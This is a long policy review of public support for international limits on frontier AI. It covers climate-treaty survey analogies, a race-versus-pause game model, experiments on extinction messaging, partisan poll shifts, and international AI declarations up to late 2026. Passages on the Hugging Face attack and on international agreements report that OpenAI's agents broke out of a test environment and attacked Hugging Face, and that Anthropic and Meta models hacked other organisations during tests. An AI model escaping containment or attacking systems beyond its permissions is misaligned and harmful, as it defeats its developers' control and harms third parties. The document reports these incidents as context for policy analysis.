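Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, ran a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People chose between climate agreements that differed in cost, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part and the penalty for missing targets. Higher costs reduced support, while wider participation and a small sanction for missing targets increased it. In the United States, features that made an agreement seem more effective and fairer raised support from 29% to 47%.

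*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* more directly compared support for acting alone with support for acting together. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in April 2019 and found more support for a domestic carbon tax when other countries adopted one too. The domestic policy was the same in both cases, so this is the closest existing model for an experiment on support for a national AI limit with and without China's participation.

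Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They analysed a 2009 survey in which people in the United States and 12 European countries said whether their own side should make every possible effort on climate regardless of what other countries do, or only match those countries' efforts. On average, 79% chose the first answer, as did 76% of Americans. In a second survey of 16 countries, including developing ones, 8% wanted their country to act only if others did. The figure was 12% in the United States and 2% in China.

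The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. People can agree in principle that their country should do its best regardless of others without giving anything up, whereas respondents in the conjoint experiment saw what each agreement would cost and compared it with an alternative. A person can sincerely believe their country should act even if others don't, and still like a carbon tax better when other countries adopt it too.

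Tingley and Tomz also found that when another country doesn't cooperate, few people want their own country to pollute more in return. Many people did support punishing the polluter in some other area, for example with economic sanctions or public criticism at the UN, especially when it was breaking a treaty. A treaty may therefore help to deter cheating by making voters more willing to support punishment.

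However, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* that a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy only if the pledge was unconditional. They ran three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions. If the same is true of AI, an American offer to pause if China pauses would do little to persuade the Chinese public, although Americans might accept it more readily than an unconditional offer.

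Support for limits on AI probably depends more on what other countries do than support for climate action does. If the United States cuts its emissions and China doesn't, the climate is still slightly better off, and China hasn't gained a military advantage from the American cuts. With AI, the country that stops may lose power to the one that continues. It may not be any safer either, because a single uncontrolled system built elsewhere could do the harm that the pause was meant to prevent. The share of Americans who want their country to act on climate even if it acts alone is therefore probably a poor guide to how many would want it to stop AI development alone.

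The finding that participation matters should carry over, but which countries join will probably matter more than how many. A treaty that included 160 countries but not China would leave out most of the foreign developers that worry Americans. The results on sanctions should carry over too, although the United States already restricts some chip exports to China and so has less left to threaten it with.

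### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Even if voters accept a mutual pause, governments may be tempted to break it. The usual argument is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues argue that whether it is one depends on how bad a loss of control would be, and their model can be used to quantify this claim.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Pausing means taking every precaution, which is slower but safe. Racing is faster, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 point to the winner and, if the winner takes all, 0 to the loser. If the winner loses control, both states lose C points, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

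A state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] − P(lose) × (1 − r) × C,

where s is the state's own level of safety and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Two equal rivals that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. With a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68% of the time. Its payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.58 − 0.10C.

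In the first case, neither government thinks losing control would do any harm (C = 0). In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| C = 0 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.58 |
| A races | 0.58, 0.32 | 0.43, 0.43 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (0.58 versus 0.50) or races (0.43 versus 0.32). The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.43 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

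Now suppose that losing control is as bad as victory is good (C = 1).

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.48 |
| A races | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A now does slightly better by pausing too, so neither side has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if A expects B to race, A should still race. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. An agreement is most useful here because it can change those expectations without changing what either country wants.

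For equal rivals, this world covers values of C from about 0.76 to about 2.17. Above 2.17, each state is better off pausing even if the other races. At C = 3, for example, if its rival races, A gets 0.02 by pausing and −0.03 by racing.

The same thresholds help explain the polls. Someone who values the outcomes as this model does would race whatever the rival did if they put C below 0.76, and would stop even alone if they put it above 2.17. People in between would stop only if the rival did too. Poll questions about falling behind mostly identify people worried enough to stop alone, so they can miss those who would support a mutual pause purely out of national self-interest.

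Oddly, two states that pause in the model still compete for the prize, only more carefully, and one of them eventually wins it. The calculation therefore supports a delay until superintelligence is safe. A permanent ban would have to be worth more than a careful race, and the table can't show whether it would be.

### Cheating, unequal leads and disagreement about risk

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states choose only once, so a country can't join a pause and secretly break it later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that problem with illustrative numbers. A follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag and twice the estimate by Scher and colleagues for China.

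The stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly restarted would need only 5.74 months to reach the frozen frontier. The leader would have less time to discover this and respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

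AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these periods. Gan's figures aren't predictions, but they suggest that a treaty will become harder to keep over time unless it becomes easier to verify. Limiting the growth of computing power as well should slow this process. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets, which governments care about.

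A different problem arises when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues has a 73% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and C is still 1. The leader is better off pausing whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. The follower is better off racing, because a careful contest would probably leave it with nothing. It would keep to a mutual pause only if C were at least 1.57, about twice the threshold for equal rivals. This complicates Amodei's plan to slow American companies while widening their lead over China, because a wider lead gives China less reason to pause.

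Gan's model gives a reason to worry about equal computing power instead. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Both results can hold, because a larger gap gives the follower more reason to cheat but also gives the other side more time to react.

The most serious difficulty may be that the two governments disagree about the risk. A mutual pause requires both to think a loss of control is bad enough, so it depends on the less worried one. If that government thinks C is close to zero, it races, and a moderately worried rival then races as well. Roussel and colleagues' argument that perceived risk is rising therefore has to hold in both countries, but most of their evidence comes from the West.

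The probability of losing control matters as much as how bad it would be. Suppose a government accepts that racing against a paused rival gives it a 68% chance of winning, but puts the risk of losing control at 1% rather than 15%. It would keep to a mutual pause only if losing control were about 25 times as bad as victory is good. Human extinction might well be that bad, but a government could also see losing control as an expensive accident. Expert opinion won't settle the probability soon. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after reviewing surveys of researchers, while Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down.

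Besides fear of AI, a tolerable second place can make a pause stable. The tables assume that the loser of the race gets nothing. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, equal rivals would keep to a mutual pause even at C = 0, because they would gain less from racing than they would lose from the 15% risk of failure. Campaigners could therefore help their cause by persuading people that second place is tolerable. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 43% thought a Chinese lead in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, but only 23% of Generation Z did.

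## Whether attention itself changes opinion

In a 2024 experiment, Americans who had just read five news items about AI catastrophe rated AI's potential to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who had read nothing. Attention to AI risk can therefore change people's beliefs, at least for a few minutes, but nobody has shown that it increases support for international limits. Since 2023, Democrats' and Republicans' opinions have moved in opposite directions despite the same surges in news coverage.

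### Does attention cause worry?

People who worry about AI favour limits more than others do, and they also tend to have more contact with it. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People may become afraid because they pay attention to AI and learn about the danger. Or the worry may come first, since someone who already feels uneasy about AI is more likely to click on an article about it, and editors commission more of what readers click on.

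Distrust could also cause both the worry about AI and the support for limits. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, not as a separate problem. In its June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of respondents thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Poorer respondents worried more. If distrust is the cause, people would want AI companies restrained whatever the news was about. However, in a separate survey by Clearer Thinking, a statistical model based on respondents' characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so disadvantage alone doesn't explain who worries.

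The release of ChatGPT also makes it harder to tell whether attention itself changes opinion, because it gave journalists and the public a new reason to focus on AI and worry about it at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the release increased interest and investment in generative AI, which then increased concern about existential risk.

Ordinary polls can't separate these explanations. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people who see AI as risky prefer safety rules has the same problem, since respondents had already formed their views of the risk before the survey. An experiment that randomly assigns who reads the warnings avoids this, because readers and non-readers will on average be equally worried and equally distrustful beforehand.

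### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

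The extinction headlines probably did persuade people, but not by much. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

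Respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so the rating also isn't quite a measure of worry. A person can conclude that AI could kill everyone without thinking that it will. The later experiments included separate questions about likelihood and impact, but Hoes and Gilardi describe only the effect on capability as consistent.

The main aim of the experiments was to test the common criticism that people who warn about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already doing. If the critics were right, the extinction headlines should have made people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, people became slightly more concerned about them. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. That is the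 best evidence for distraction, but the larger third experiment didn't replicate it. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely.

Politicians and regulators may be easier to distract than readers, because time spent on superintelligence leaves them less time for issues like hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not rule this out.

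### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

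Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

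Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The arguments may work mainly on people who haven't heard them, in which case a second or third surge of publicity would persuade fewer people than the first. But attendees reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might be more inclined to say they had known little.

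Before the talk, newcomers and people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates. If earlier exposure to the arguments had made a lasting difference, those who knew the subject should have started higher. Perhaps the effect had worn off. More likely, newcomers go to a talk about a book with that title only if they are already uneasy. The audience was unusual, since the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5% in response to a similar question in a 2023 survey.

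Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of sitting in a room with a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd. Anonymous answers reduce the social pressure but don't remove it. Soares was also both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The study is decent evidence that the event changed some interested people's minds that evening, but weak evidence about how publicity affects the general public. The survey asked only whether the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 93% had agreed before Soares spoke. It didn't ask about a treaty, although MIRI had drafted one.

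### Which messages persuade

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), whether something has actually happened matters more than who gives the warning. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July 2026, Engagious tried to make people worry about catastrophe by citing the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described the attack on Hugging Face instead, and Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

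The August script also admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it did better. Engagious gives no figures for the comparison. But if most participants really hadn't heard of the attack, news about AI incidents might still persuade many more people.

The July groups also cast doubt on whether people need to worry about AI to support regulating it. Participants supported six policies, including government testing, an emergency off switch and stricter controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But none of these policies would cap the capabilities of American AI, and it is much harder to see why someone who doesn't fear superintelligence would give up better AI to prevent it.

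Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about things other than extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Films about nuclear war did move the public, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities.

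This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The study also predates the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. A campaign about children could succeed without increasing support for a treaty, because parents angry about chatbots may be satisfied with age checks.

Small pilots by advocates report larger effects. Wilson, who favours spreading such material, had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people whether an article has changed their views encourages them to say yes. Comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't read it would be more convincing.

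### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies reports what participants thought weeks later. Research on persuasion in general suggests that much of the effect would have faded by then. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's opinions by 7.3 percentage points during a conversation, but only 0.4 points remained when the researchers contacted the same people again that September. The effect of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a larger share lasted, with 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect on British adults' political views still present after a month.

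If the effect of headlines about extinction faded at the slower of these rates, an effect of 0.28 points would shrink to about 0.11 after a month. At the rate for human persuaders, it would shrink to under 0.02. These figures are only illustrations, since reading headlines isn't much like having a conversation. News coverage also goes on for months, so new stories can replace what people forget. If so, worry should rise while AI is in the news and fall when it isn't, which is roughly what happened to Americans' fear of extinction between 2023 and 2026.

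### No proper test on international limits

Apart from some very small pilots, no experiment appears to have tested whether messages about AI risk increase support for an international limit. The closest is a survey experiment from before ChatGPT, which the research organisation GovAI describes in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers gave Americans different messages about AI and the rivalry with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most messages had little effect. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not increase support for cooperation.

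*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot in which 42 people considered an AI-driven conflict between nations. They put the chance of a robust mutual pause by the United States and China at 19% with the scenario and 13% without it. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. These estimates are forecasts rather than preferences, but they could still matter to people who would support a pause only if they expected other countries to join.

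Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups were conditional cooperators of this kind. They worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A few men in a focus group can't represent voters as a whole, but their reasoning suggests that warnings about AI and worries about China could together produce support for a treaty. By contrast, the China argument on its own raised support for rapid development by 14 points in the poll by America's New Majority Project.

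### Before and after the surges

The timing of the 2023 surge is consistent with attention changing opinion, but also with ChatGPT itself changing it. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 points, and the share of Republicans by 14, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). We would expect such similar changes if both groups were reacting to the same thing and neither party's leaders had told them what to think.

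Warnings about extinction seem to have influenced opinion less than the technology itself did. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the press again ran many apocalyptic stories. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of jobs, society and everyday life. Both figures had barely changed since earlier that year.

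The evidence for September 2026 conflicts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's post, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same for Britain. But opinion on the pace of AI appears to have barely changed between February and October, and 71% of Americans had already told YouGov (2026) in May that AI was moving too fast.

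A comparison by ideology is better evidence that the events of the summer mattered. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise should have added about five points to the national figure. Yet that figure was no higher in April 2026 than three years earlier. Either moderates had become less worried, or much of the increase among liberals came after April.

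### How Democrats and Republicans changed places

Pew's national figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but over that period concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. The unchanged national figure therefore doesn't show that three years of news had no effect.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 2022 | 31% | 45% |
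| | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 58% | 70% |
| | June 2026 | 75% | 68% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times) | October 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |

To explain such patterns, the political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people who follow politics take cues from politicians on their own side. In his account, attentive people in both parties move in the same direction while politicians agree on an issue, but move apart once politicians divide along party lines, and those with the strongest political loyalties move furthest. The almost equal rises of 2023 fit the first situation, and the years since fit the second. Pew found that concern rose from 45% to 63% among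 liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among more moderate members of both parties.

The parties had already changed places by June 2026, before Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax in September, so his remark can't have started the shift. The biggest change came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when a nine-point Republican lead in concern disappeared. Trump won the election and returned to office in that period, so his administration's support for the AI industry is a more plausible cue than any single remark.

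Democrats may have been reacting to the companies too. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. If Democrats came to distrust AI because its makers seemed close to Trump, distrust and party loyalty are not really rival explanations. Some of the shift may also have happened without anyone changing their mind about AI. Voters who liked the technology and moved to the Republicans in 2024 would have lowered the party's average concern about it.

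Politicians and officials seem to have divided before voters did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were already less supportive of rules to make AI safe, robust and fair in 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were more worried than Democratic voters. Republican voters later moved toward their officials' position. However, the officials may simply have disliked regulation in general.

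Trump's remark may have widened the gap. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast appears to have dropped from 66% in late spring to about half in October. Differences in sampling and wording might explain the drop, but AP-NORC's very low share of undecided respondents can't, because only about one Republican in twenty had been undecided in the spring. Gallup's 2026 survey doesn't fit the idea that Republicans are following Trump towards enthusiasm for AI. They were still the most trusting group, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any party group.

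### Is AI still a bipartisan issue?

Several pollsters think attention itself changes opinion. CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults on September 16–18 and reported that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

The partisan gap in views of AI varies with the question. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Politico's poll the same month, according to figures in The Blaze, 72% of Kamala Harris's voters and 61% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of each group thought this almost certain. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch.

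Republicans may be comfortable with the language of safety even when they reject the language of risk or regulation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly predicted that Republicans would accept moderation of AI systems more readily for safety, which fits conservative ideas about security, than for reducing bias. A treaty that both parties present as a way to keep AI under American control might therefore stay bipartisan for longer than one they present as regulation.

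Party leaders can also change their cues. After the November summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. If he signed an agreement containing a real limit, Zaller's theory predicts that Republican voters would become more supportive of it, whatever they had thought of the warnings in September.

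## What governments have agreed to internationally

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, governments issued more than a dozen international declarations, resolutions and understandings on AI. No state promised in any of them to slow, cap or forbid the development of more capable AI. The United States and China have agreed with each other to talk, to alert each other to incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. Most of the leaders who ask for stronger measures, such as mandatory tests and an international body that could verify compliance, govern countries without a leading AI company.

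### Bletchley, Seoul and the first treaty

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments and the EU supported its declaration, according to Computer Weekly, and the United States and China signed. The signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", as the UK government put it. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that they also set themselves the tasks of identifying and studying the risks they shared and developing policies to deal with them, including better tests and more openness from companies. Each country remained free to choose its own policies, so the declaration counts as dialogue, the first level of commitment.

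At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China and the United States emphasised different dangers. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Even so, both countries accepted in writing later that year that developers might lose control of frontier AI, more than two and a half years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

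A smaller group, made up of ten countries and the EU but not China, went further in Seoul in May 2024. They signed a leaders' declaration and agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The UK government announced that the network would share information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". This is the second level, sharing information on incidents, but only among allies.

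The strictest promise in Seoul came from sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. They pledged to define which risks they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the pledge includes no penalty for changing them.

The first binding treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and China did not. States that ratify the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This duty relates to the fourth level, banned uses, but it does not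 require states to ban any.

The treaty is even weaker on development. It exempts systems still in research and development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States also don't have to apply it to national security. A company training a dangerous model would usually fall outside it. The United States signed the treaty under Joe Biden, but signing without ratifying doesn't oblige a country to carry out a treaty.

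Biden also reached an understanding with Xi in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This also belongs to the fourth level. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision.

### Paris and the UN panel

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement with 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India. They made open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe AI a priority, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The United States and Britain did not sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticise excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.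 Countries that don't sign such statements therefore don't always want weaker ones.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members endorsed the resolution unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue lets governments compare policies. Neither can make rules or covers military AI, so the resolution committed members to little.

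A month later, in September, the Trump administration made clear that it had conceded little. When the Security Council debated AI, many speakers wanted formal controls on its military use. Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 against weapons that kill without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly still launched the Global Dialogue the next day.

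### Competing projects in 2026

The summit series that began as the AI Safety Summit met in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary and set no limit on AI development. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at the summit, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A day earlier, Guterres had said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries".

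The General Assembly had scheduled the Global Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, wanted the panel and the dialogue to deliver "practical outcomes", according to People's Daily Online's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. The panel has produced at least one, its September brief on misaligned agents. The dialogue remains at the first level because it cannot bind anyone.

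The two leading AI powers also promoted initiatives of their own. At a conference in Shanghai, Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and help for poorer countries to develop AI. Representatives of more than 70 states and international organisations welcomed the proposal at a Chinese briefing about the conference in July, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), which relied on Chinese state media. The United States had presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to partner countries in June. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," said Jacob Helberg, the American official who unveiled it, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Neither initiative would slow AI development, because China's is about sharing AI and the American one is about building it.

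Access to AI was also the urgent subject when the G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Evian in June. Trump had just told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restriction, and Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders also promised to coordinate more closely on frontier AI and asked officials to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

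America's allies may be reluctant to press it to limit AI development because they want the best American models, partly to defend themselves against cyberattacks. They could ask for both access to current models and limits on future ones, but at Evian they asked only for access.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their call for control of frontier AI models on September 21, the day before the General Assembly's debate opened. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of them are Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. News reports disagreed about how many countries had joined. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026)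 gave the number as 21, perhaps by counting Finland twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the official list.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Most of this belongs to levels two and three. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that the leaders did not call outright for a slowdown, and Hindustan Times added that they left the thresholds for later negotiations.

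Testing before release would also fail to prevent some of the incidents that alarmed governments, because they happened during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked other organisations during tests, The Straits Times reported. To prevent such attacks, governments would need rules about how companies build and contain models before release. Those rules would come much closer to limiting development.

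Støre compared the proposed AI oversight body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The agency is a good precedent for getting governments to accept foreign inspectors. But its inspectors mostly check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making them, and the countries that already had the weapons kept them. An AI body that worked the same way could inspect countries such as Finland and Kenya thoroughly without slowing AI development at companies in California or Beijing.

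### The United States and China at the UN

Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" of control for AI. The longer extract in RedState's *Trump* (2026) is less dismissive of control itself. Trump said that "we have to be careful", that the Justice Department had already acted on AI "very powerfully", and that law enforcement would rein things in if necessary. The objection is therefore partly about who exercises control, since on this view the US government may restrain an American company, as it did that summer, but a foreign inspector may not.

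Kratsios made the same argument in the Security Council the next day. He said Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans and added, "You should do the same for your people," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He also ruled out a pause, which is what campaigners most want, saying the technology's rapid advance "is not a reason to pause its further development", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

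Fu Cong disagreed about global governance and wanted a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards, better laws and emergency measures, according to the Russian site CNews (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue digital hegemony. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as open to international oversight within a UN framework.

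That difference is real, but it isn't about slowing AI development. None of the measures Fu listed would cap how capable AI may become, and he gave development the same weight as safety. A system based on consensus would also let any government, including China's, block a rule.

China has not refused a slowdown as bluntly as the United States has. After Amodei and other Western AI leaders asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained that talk of threats made cooperation harder, but the spokesperson was responding to the proposed chip limits, not to a proposed slowdown. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had called for stricter government control of AI that same month, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. Chen cited political stability, foreign cyberattacks and military competition with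 countries such as the United States. A government with those priorities may control its AI companies tightly and still want them to build the most capable models they can.

France came closest to endorsing a limit. It justified bringing AI to the Council by arguing that AI puts cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Taken literally, this would limit the pace of AI development, but Macron had said a day earlier that France would join the AI race.

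Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto any binding limit the UN Security Council tries to impose.

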